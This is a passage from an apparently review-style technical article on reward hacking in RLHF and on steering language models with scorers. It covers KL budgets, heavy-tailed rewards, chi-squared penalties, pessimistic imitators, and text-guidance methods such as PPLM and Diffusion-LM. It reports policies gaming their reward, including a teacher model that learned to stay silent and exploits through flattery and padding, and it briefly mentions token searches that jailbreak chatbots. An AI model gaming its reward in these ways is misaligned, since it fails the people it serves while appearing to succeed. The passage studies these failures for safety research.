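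The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was too small to matter once the policy found a strategy with high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They therefore built a limit into the network. Each episode had a KL budget, and the network set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats, raising the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. Of the seven runs, they discarded one 10-nat run because it earned far less reward than the others.

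The 20-nat policy learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. This works because rewards are summed and silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit. If a friendly exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 1 point, while a silent one takes 10 tokens and earns 0.5, then in 250 tokens the friendly teacher earns 5 points and the silent teacher earns 12.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more replies.

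Most of the policy's KL divergence came from the first few responses. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral gave a high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence, as with the repetition loops in GPT-2. The 10-nat policy had too small a KL budget to force silence every time or to change the spacing, but it used nearly all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

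GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the less heavily optimized model won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Untuned Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
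| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These budgets are small compared with the KL divergences in many earlier PPO experiments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low KL divergence doesn't by itself prevent degenerate text, at least when that text is simple. Ordinary training produced the bad policy, so the problem isn't confined to proofs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the gap between the imitating model and the people it imitates. A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in 22,026 (e^10) attempts. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that the policy must be more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from. This seems likely for conversations, but nobody measured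 it, and web text also contains blank forms and templates in which an empty line after "Teacher:" would be normal.

The reward was also deliberately poor. Nobody would choose a student's sentiment as the sole measure of teaching, and a reward model trained on human comparisons of whole conversations would probably penalize silence. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to confirm the theory directly. Silence was a simple behaviour that happened to earn a high reward, so the theorem's claim that high-reward behaviour is simple *because* it maximizes reward remains untested.

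### Total KL and KL per token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the average KL divergence per token, the share of empty responses stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats.

Most of the policy's KL divergence comes from the switch to silence, and a longer episode leaves more time after the switch. A 20-nat policy over 512 tokens was silent much more reliably than a 10-nat policy over 256 tokens, though both average about 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL divergence of an episode instead of the average per token.

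This matters more as episodes grow longer. Even a limit of 0.04 nats per token allows a total of 4,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy can concentrate that divergence in a few decisions.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The silent teacher's strategy required 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that, with some reward functions, a policy could get any amount of reward with almost none.

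They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. What matters is how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Personal wealth is a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average. Height is light-tailed, and nobody is twice as tall as average.

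The theorem applies when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average. For any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a policy with an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$. If true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

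Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. For a high threshold $t$, the policy raises the chance of exceeding $t$ to $1/\sqrt{t}$ and otherwise writes as the reference model does. For the last column, we assume that true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it can rise by at most the square root of twice the KL divergence.

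| Threshold $t$ | Chance under reference model | Chance under policy | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in reward | Largest possible gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 150 | 0.66 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0.09 |

In each successive row of the table, the reward is larger and the KL divergence is smaller. KL divergence counts only the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, and here that logarithm grows far more slowly than the reward. With a light tail, such as a chance of $e^{-x}$ that the reward exceeds $x$, the logarithm and the reward grow together. Giving rewards above 10,000 a probability of 1 in 100 would then take about 100 nats and raise the average reward by about 100 points.

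Other ways of searching have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses with a reward above some threshold and raising the threshold. If the error in the reward is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the responses that pass end up no better on average than ordinary ones, because nearly all of them pass due to a huge error.

### Light tails are not enough

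When errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy rises without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw their gold score fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

They give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Responses within one point of average have errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses have no error. Now keep only responses that score above 6. About 1 response in 800 gets there by being ordinary and having a large error, while only about 1 in a billion gets there by being that good. However high the threshold, the average quality of what passes never rises above 1. (The paper says it falls to 0, but with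 these numbers it approaches 1.)

Fluent exploits look a lot like this, since moderate errors on common kinds of text are enough to fool the search.

### The tails of two reward models

To see whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama responses roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed, but Llama's responses are much closer to what a policy would write.

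Samples of this size are too small to detect anything that happens once in a trillion responses. So the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token strings, using an existing method for breaking chatbots' safety training. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats, or −10 nats for each of its 133 tokens.

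A policy that returned this string 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise wrote as Llama does, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The string resembles a fooling image, since an optimizer found it by changing tokens directly. But the generative prior works as intended here, because the string is so improbable under Llama that a policy with the same KL divergence would gain far more reward by picking the best of Llama's own responses.

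The evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings and tested only two reward models, both small and old by 2026 standards. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Strictly speaking, scores for texts of limited length can't be heavy-tailed, because one of those texts must have the highest score, but a few extremely high scores would have much the same effect as a heavy tail.

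Rewards that don't come from a reward model may be worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the researchers' post about the theorem, mentions profits, physics simulations where a bug can produce values thousands of times too large, and raters a model could trick into writing down an enormous number.

### Existence and training

The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies exist at low KL divergence, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues stress that these policies are only one of many families with high reward. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case true quality might increase too.

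*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally claimed that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by its behaviour. A reader objected in the comments that training can reinforce the extreme responses only if it samples some of them, and that a reward large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be trivial to catch as an outlier. One of the researchers agreed the criticism was fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future methods that might learn such behaviour without ever visibly trying it.

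In the numerical example, even the mildest policy relies on responses that the reference model writes once in a trillion attempts. A run that sampled a million responses from that model would have a one-in-a-million chance of seeing one. Training could still reach such responses through intermediate steps, each slightly more rewarding than the last, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that such a path exists.

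So neither paper shows that typical RLHF fails, and in practice RLHF usually improves the model. Kwa and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the KL penalty alone can't explain this success. The objection applies less to the silent teacher, which training did find, though the reward was unusually easy to exploit.

### Limiting the reward or the ratio

The simplest remedy for heavy tails is to limit the reward, for example by clipping every score to between 0 and 1. This rules out unlimited gains at low KL divergence, but it can also remove information that people care about. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward would be the same for a large loss and a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't prevent exploits that earn an ordinary high score, such as staying silent.

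*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also suggests limiting how many times more probable the policy can make any action than the base model does. Best-of-$n$ has such a limit built in, and penalties based on chi-squared divergence work in a similar way during training.

### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, without taking the logarithm as KL divergence does:

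$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

The difference is small for common outputs and enormous for rare ones.

| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Drops one of two equally likely answers | 0.69 | 1 |
| Writes one-in-a-million gibberish half the time | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| Always does what the reference model does once in 22,026 attempts | 10 | 22,025 |
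| Follows the last row of the heavy-tail table | 0.0045 | $10^{16}$ |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. Let $c$ be the correlation between the reward in use and the true reward, over outputs of the reference model. Measure gains in both rewards in standard deviations, again under the reference model. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

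With a correlation of 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a measured gain of 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.40. With a correlation of 0.5, the same divergence and measured gain don't guarantee any increase. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, likewise argues that a weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty to keep the policy closer to the reference model. However, developers can only estimate the correlation, because they don't have the true reward.

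Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on RLHF with a gold reward model and a smaller proxy, as Gao and colleagues had done. The untuned model scored 16.37. Tuning without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while tuning raised it to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. These are medians over five runs. The KL runs varied by about 0.27 and the chi-squared runs by about 0.07, so chi-squared was more consistent, but its advantage in score is not clear. The KL penalty worked reasonably well here, and nearly all of the benefit came from having some penalty.

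The larger gains in "Correlated Proxies" came from changing what the penalty compares. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the policy gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money. Each action looked much like the reference policy's, but over time they pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in individual actions failed to improve on the reference policy. Penalizing differences in the situations the policy reached over time and the actions it took in them cut losses by about a third, with either kind of divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

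The penalty on situations has no simple formula, so developers have to train an extra network alongside the policy to estimate it. The theorem also guarantees only that the policy won't end up worse than the reference policy, not that it will improve.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on human comparisons by inverting the formula for the best KL-penalized policy. The paper's method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm.

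If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference policy. Under χPO, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is about 485 million times under the KL penalty and 21 times under χPO. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the comparison data covers well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every candidate policy.

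The same limit also restricts good behaviour. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and receives a reward of 1 for success. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best KL-penalized policy solves it 69 per cent of the time, while the best policy under χPO's combined penalty would solve it only about 0.09 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that χPO may be too cautious, but argue that a well-chosen $\beta$ avoids this when data is limited. However, the ideal $\beta$ depends on how well the data covers the best policy, which developers don't know, and it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from the data.

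### An imitator that asks for help

A chi-squared penalty still compares the policy with an imperfect imitation of people. Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator instead, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose the set contains two models, one giving two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other giving them 0.5 and 0.5. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.5 and 0.4. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks the person what to do.

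If the set of plausible models includes an accurate model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. One plausible model that rules out silence is enough to stop the policy from choosing silence. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

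Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for language. The exact version is impossible to compute, and a practical version would need a set of models that reliably includes an accurate one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models separately might be progress toward this, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a mistake could be catastrophic. Someone also has to be available to answer the imitator's requests. In theory these become rarer over time, although they may never stop, and in an extreme case the plausible models could differ so much that the imitator permits nothing.

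The researchers acknowledge that the method also limits what a system can achieve. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do something that people couldn't do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate what normal behaviour would be there. The first commenter thought rewards extrapolate further. People can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when they would not have taken the steps that led to it. At those steps, a pessimistic imitator would probably have to stop and ask someone who doesn't know the answer either.

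## Image methods tried on text, 2019 to 2026: why they carry over poorly

Chi-squared penalties and pessimistic imitators are meant to control a policy whose weights change during training. Most of the image methods avoided that difficulty by freezing the generator and steering its output with the scorer's gradient. Since 2019, several groups have tried to steer language models the same way, with some success, but text is harder to steer, partly because it consists of discrete tokens.

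### Gaps between words

Text can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can, because there is no token slightly closer to "great" than "fine" is. However, a language model represents each token as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that can be changed gradually. Reward models also use embeddings, so one can calculate the gradient of the score with respect to an embedding and move the embedding in the direction that raises the score. The resulting vector almost never matches the embedding of an actual token.

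Rounding to the nearest token may not help. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "fine" at (0, 0), "dull" at (1, −0.5) and "great" at (2, 1), and the score of a film review rises most steeply when the first number increases. A step of 0.4 from "fine" lands at (0.4, 0), where the nearest word is still "fine", so rounding undoes the step. A step of 1 lands at (1, 0), where the nearest word is "dull". The gradient is correct for very small changes to the embedding, but switching from "fine" to either of the other words is a large change.

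Pixel searches also benefit because a small change to an image doesn't alter what a person sees in it, even if it fools a classifier. In text, changing one token can reverse the meaning, as in "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe." The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, and a scorer that tracks meaning must sometimes give very different scores to nearly identical texts.

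### Probability instead of reach

The 2016 image generator took 4,096 numbers as input, while a 256-by-256-pixel colour picture has 196,608 numbers. A smooth function of 4,096 inputs can reach only a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions within the space of all such pictures. Nearly every pattern of static lies off that surface, so no input will produce it.

An ordinary language model has no such restriction. It gives each possible next token $k$ a raw score $\eta_k$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

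$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{\eta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token some probability at every step, and every string therefore has some probability too. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{56}$ strings of 12 tokens, and it could in principle write any of them. Its range is all text, and the prior makes gibberish improbable but not impossible.

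This difference depends more on the kind of generator than on the medium. Diffusion models usually add random noise as they generate, so they too give some probability density to every picture. Developers can strictly limit what text a frozen language model can generate by using a sampling method such as nucleus sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

### Plug and Play Language Models

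The first of these attempts, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), took its name and approach from the Plug and Play image generators of 2016. Jason Yosinski, one of the senior authors, had also worked on the fooling images of 2014. The method combined a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with a small scorer, which was either a list of topic words or a classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. The target has the same form as in the image work, with a text replacing the picture and an attribute, such as "positive" or "about science", replacing the category.

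GPT-2 predicts each token from the latest token and a stored set of internal activations that represent the earlier text. The method changes those activations instead of the tokens:

1. Run GPT-2 on the text so far and estimate how likely the passage is to have the attribute.
2. Trace the gradient back to the stored activations and adjust them to raise that likelihood, usually 3 to 10 times.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for the next token and draw one.
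4. Start again with the longer text.

The activations are continuous, so they can change gradually, and the output still consists of real tokens. But the classifier has to score a token that the model hasn't sampled yet. Dathathri and colleagues gave it the probability-weighted average of the possible tokens' embeddings, and acknowledged that this biases the estimate.

They also warned that, left unchecked, the method would soon produce fooling examples in text. They used two terms to keep the output fluent. The first is a KL penalty between the changed and original predictions for the next token, with a weight of 0.01. The second, called fusion, mixes the changed probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original probabilities $p$:

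$$p_{\text{final}}(k) \propto \tilde p(k)^{\gamma} \, p(k)^{1-\gamma}$$

Values of $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well, though the correction is fairly weak at 0.9. If steering makes two tokens equally likely when GPT-2 originally gave one near certainty and the other a one-in-a-million chance, fusion at $\gamma = 0.9$ only reduces the second token's share from 50 to about 20 per cent. When the researchers drew several samples, they also discarded the most repetitive ones.

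People judged whether each passage had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

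For topics, which GPT-2 rarely raised by itself, steering a sample worked much better than choosing the best of several ordinary samples. For sentiment, selection worked about as well as steering one sample and produced more fluent text. The researchers point out that GPT-2 is already fairly likely to write a negative sentence, for example. A search that only selects from the prior can therefore match gradient steering when the target is common.

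Steering also did well against reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons on writing positive text, annotators rated 84.4 per cent of the steered samples positive, compared with 13.3 per cent of samples from a GPT-2 tuned as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. However, an automatic classifier rated 77.8 per cent of the tuned model's samples positive, and that model had been trained to continue passages from books, not openings such as "The potato".

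Even with the weights frozen, the search could still reach unrealistic text. Dathathri and colleagues cite other work from 2019 that steered a pretrained language model into reproducing arbitrary sentences. The fluency terms therefore had to keep the text realistic, which the limited range of the 2016 generator had partly done for images.

### Diffusion-LM

A left-to-right model can't revise earlier words. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) instead moved the diffusion process into embedding space. The model starts with a random vector for each position in the text and gradually removes noise from all of them together. A classifier can steer the vectors while they are still noisy, as in image guidance.

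The last step should leave each vector exactly on a word's embedding, but the model often produced vectors that did not commit to a single word. Li and colleagues addressed this partly in training, by making the model predict the finished vectors directly at every step. During generation they also used a "clamping trick", which moves each predicted vector to the nearest word before the next round of denoising:

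$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\; \text{Clamp}\big(f_\theta(x_t, t)\big) + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha}\; \epsilon$$

Here $f_\theta(x_t, t)$ is the prediction, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ sets how much noise remains. Image generators don't need this because rounding a pixel to the nearest available brightness makes no visible difference.

Guidance also needed an extra term. At each step, the method raises

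$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$$

where $c$ is the property that the text should have and $\lambda$ is the weight on fluency. Earlier methods for steering diffusion models had left out the first term, but the researchers found it instrumental for fluent text. They also took three gradient steps for each denoising step, while the image methods took one, so the stronger push from the classifier may be part of the reason.

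The table shows how often the output had the requested property. FUDGE, an existing method, adjusts a language model's next-token probabilities with a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have that property. The last column gives results for a GPT-2 trained separately for each task.

| Request | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | GPT-2 trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a given fact | 69.9% | 81.2% | 72.5% |
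| Follow a sequence of parts of speech | 27.0% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Match a grammatical tree | 17.9% | 86.0% | 64.8% |
| Put a type of phrase in a given place | 54.2% | 93.8% | 26.3% |

The earlier plug-and-play method included the fact only 9.9 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues think it suits broad attributes better than specific ones.

This is the best evidence that guidance can carry over to text. The model's advantage was greatest for grammatical structure, where it helps to work on the whole sentence at once. In one sample, the model made a phrase one word too long but left out a conjunction, so the rest of the sentence still fitted the syntax tree.

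But the generative prior was weak. The models had 80 million parameters, were trained on either 50,000 restaurant reviews or 98,000 short stories, and predicted text less well than ordinary language models of the same design. They were also about seven times slower, even with a tenth of the usual number of denoising steps. Combining two classifiers reduced fluency. The fluency score (lower is better) was 2.55 when the request was a fact, 3.71 when it was a grammatical tree, and 5.92 when it was both.

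### Fluent dreaming

Researchers can also search for text that strongly activates part of a network, as they do with images. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) looked for prompts that do this for a chosen part of Pythia-12B, an open language model. They call this dreaming, as in DeepDream. Earlier researchers had optimized embeddings and then replaced each with the nearest token, but the replacement could lose most of the activation gained.

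Thompson and colleagues therefore searched over real tokens. They maximized

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \times \text{(average surprise per token)}$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation caused by prompt $t$, and the surprise comes from a language model. The search works like this:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different weight $\lambda$ on fluency.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 promising replacements for each position.
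3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token, and run the model on all of them.
4. Keep the best variant for each value of $\lambda$, and repeat 300 times.

A text search can use the gradient only to pick candidates, and must then run each one through the model, which means testing about 77,000 variants in a single search. A pixel search can take the gradient step directly.

The aim of one experiment was to make "dog" the most likely next token without using the word in the prompt. The last column compares the probability of "dog" with that of the most likely other token.

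| Prompt | Perplexity | "dog" against the next best token |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 72 | 0.2 times as likely |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 91 | 2.6 times |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 341 | 36 times |
| "canine reading Bh triv", then punctuation and "The" | 18,840 | 101 times |

Typical 12-token passages from the model's training data have a perplexity of about 40, and values up to about 365 are within two standard deviations of the average. The third prompt is just inside the normal range by this measure, though it hardly reads as English. Allowing complete gibberish raised perplexity 55-fold but increased the dominance of "dog" less than threefold.

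Some results resembled the patterned fooling images, which often repeated one feature of a category. A neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e." responded even more strongly to combinations such as "example f.ie.", and it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple". Such prompts would be very hard to find in ordinary text.

The search was unreliable, however. In 60 runs on that neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random starting prompt. Changing one token sometimes reduced a neuron's activation almost to zero. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone may ruin the word, so the search gets stuck even when changing both would help.

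Requiring fluency removed much of the advantage of searching. In a further test on random directions in the model's activations, dreaming did slightly worse than the best passages in 100 million tokens of real text when prompts were limited to roughly normal perplexity, and better without that limit. This would be expected if the prior excludes most of the strange texts that a direct search exploits, although the test measured activations inside a language model, not scores from a reward model.

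Other researchers have used similar token searches to find adversarial prompts, which make chatbots produce content that their training discourages.

### Guidance in diffusion language models

Classifier-free guidance, which steers image generators without a separate scorer, came to text later. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to a model that paraphrases questions in embedding space. The model makes one prediction with the original question, $\hat y_c$, and one without it, $\hat y_u$. Guidance then exaggerates the difference:

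$$\tilde y = \hat y_u + s\,(\hat y_c - \hat y_u)$$

Near the end of generation, both predictions may be close to the same word, and any difference between them is error. Suppose the word sits at 10 on a line, and the predictions are 10.1 with the question and 9.9 without it. With $s = 2.5$, guidance returns 10.4, which quadruples the error. Buzzard found that guided vectors were often very far from any word, so rounding changed them unpredictably. Rounding both predictions before applying guidance gave better results. Gradually reducing the guidance during generation also allowed higher guidance strengths and raised peak quality.

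As with images, quality rose with guidance up to a point and then fell, while diversity declined. The best guided version scored 34.8 on BLEU, against 34.2 for clamping alone, but the overlap between different paraphrases of the same question rose from 78 to 89 out of 100. The study was small and covered only one task, and Buzzard gave the model the correct output lengths, which inflated the scores.

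Masked diffusion models don't use these vectors. They start with a row of blanks, predict a word for each, keep a few of the predictions, and predict the rest again. Guidance therefore has to change word probabilities instead of moving a picture or vector, and *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) examines whether it works the same way. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) summarizes the answer for simple cases, where guidance favours outputs that belong only to the chosen category and suppresses those shared with other categories. Strong guidance makes this effect unstable.

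Suppose that half of all cookery texts are recipes and half are restaurant reviews, while half of all travel texts are restaurant reviews and half are itineraries. If the two categories are equally common, recipes make up a quarter of all texts and restaurant reviews make up half. A guidance scale of $s$ gives each kind of cookery text a weight of

$$p(x \mid c)^s \, p(x)^{1-s}$$

At $s = 1$, recipes and reviews are equally likely. At $s = 3$, the weights are 2 and 0.5, so 80 per cent of the output should be recipes. This loss of variety is not caused by text being discrete. However, *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes good guidance in discrete spaces as an open problem and reports flaws in existing implementations.

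A separate reward model brings back the problem of gaps between word embeddings. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) used diffusion language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with language models as reward models. While a position is blank, the generator has only a probability for each word. Some earlier methods gave the reward model an average embedding, so if "good" and "bad" are equally likely, it receives a vector halfway between them. The reward model was not trained on such vectors, so its gradient there may be unreliable. Another method draws an actual word and scores that, but then applies the resulting gradient as though it had been computed at the average.

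Tejaswi and colleagues mix the two inputs:

$$e = (1 - w)\, e_{\text{average}} + w\, e_{\text{drawn}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\ln K}$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the generator's prediction at that position, and $K$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. The method mostly uses the average when the entropy is low, because the average is then already close to a real word, and mostly uses the drawn word when the entropy is very high.

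The reported results improve on earlier methods, but the mixture doesn't remove the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and probability split evenly between "good" and "bad", the entropy is 0.69 and $w$ is only 0.06. Although the two words have opposite meanings, the reward model still receives a vector almost exactly halfway between them.

The difficulty also appears outside language. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, steers masked diffusion models for DNA, proteins and small molecules towards the same target as KL-penalized tuning. Kim explains that the reward is piecewise constant in the logits. A small change in a logit usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the reward's slope is zero. When the change is large enough to select a different token, the reward jumps.

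VGAS averages over many random draws that would have chosen the same token, which makes the approximate gradient less noisy. When the reward has no usable gradient at all, it draws several complete outputs and compares each one's reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

It then makes the tokens of above-average outputs more probable. This is essentially the reinforcement learning update, applied to the sampling process while the generator's weights stay fixed.

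### Irregular token embeddings

The image manifold helped explain why robust classifiers have useful gradients, because a step along the manifold leads from one realistic image to another. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the input token embeddings of GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B have a comparably smooth structure.

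On a smooth surface, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. Doubling the distance takes in about four times as many points on a flat sheet and about eight times as many in a solid block. For each token, Robinson and colleagues counted how many other tokens lay within increasing distances of it and looked for a sudden change in the rate of growth, which would be evidence against a smooth, gently curved surface.

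They found such changes for 68 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral, and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma. Many were fragments of words or could only start a word. The test used a significance threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the researchers applied it to each token without a correction, chance alone would produce about as many rejections as they found. However, they say that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing, and these are all below one in a million, so the evidence that some tokens are irregular is stronger than the evidence for how many there are.

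For the other tokens, finding no sudden change does not show that the area around them is smooth. The test also can't distinguish a sharp point from a smooth surface that curves very tightly.

Robinson and colleagues argue that prompts containing irregular tokens will probably get less stable responses, and they prove that irregularities can carry through to the output under certain conditions. But they did not measure any responses. They also tested single tokens, not sentences, so fluent texts could still have a smooth structure in some other representation, such as a model's later layers. The gaps between tokens are the more basic problem for guidance, because they would exist even if the tokens lay on a smooth surface.

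### How discreteness may help

The obstacles to steering a language model with a scorer also make the scorer harder to exploit. In RLHF the reward model receives complete texts made of real tokens, and training uses only the resulting scores. The policy never follows the reward model's input gradient, so it can't exploit errors at input vectors that lie between those of real tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues list avoiding gradient approximation as an advantage of such methods, but note that they often need many samples or learn slowly.

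Working without gradients gives up a lot of information. A 24-token summary has about 1.2 million possible one-token changes under GPT-2's vocabulary. One gradient calculation roughly estimates how each change would affect the score, while scoring a sampled summary gives the exact score of only that summary.

Text also leaves almost no room for invisible changes. Suppose a picture has 196,608 colour values, and changing each value by one level raises the score by 0.0001. Changing them all raises the score by nearly 20 points, and a person would see no difference. A 24-token summary has only 24 places to make a change, and a reader can see any change except tricks with spaces and unusual characters.

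Doing without the gradient makes exploits harder to find, but a long enough run can still find them. The 2014 search for fooling images mostly used no gradients either, and the GPT-2 policy of 2019 reached gibberish through reinforcement learning alone. Fluent exploits such as padding and flattery can also succeed while visible, because readers may not object to them.

Still, the protection seems real. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring string by changing tokens directly, but it was too improbable under Llama for a policy to gain much from it. Better gradient methods for text could weaken this protection. Tejaswi and colleagues already train a model on its own reward-guided samples, which lets the reward model's gradient influence the weights indirectly.

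### Three causes of failure

Of the causes below, only discreteness is specific to tokens. Likelihood is also a poor measure of realism for images, since a plain grey square has a high likelihood, and image generators also drifted when tuning changed their weights.

| How the comparison fails | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient step ends between words | Discreteness | Unfinished vectors in Diffusion-LM |
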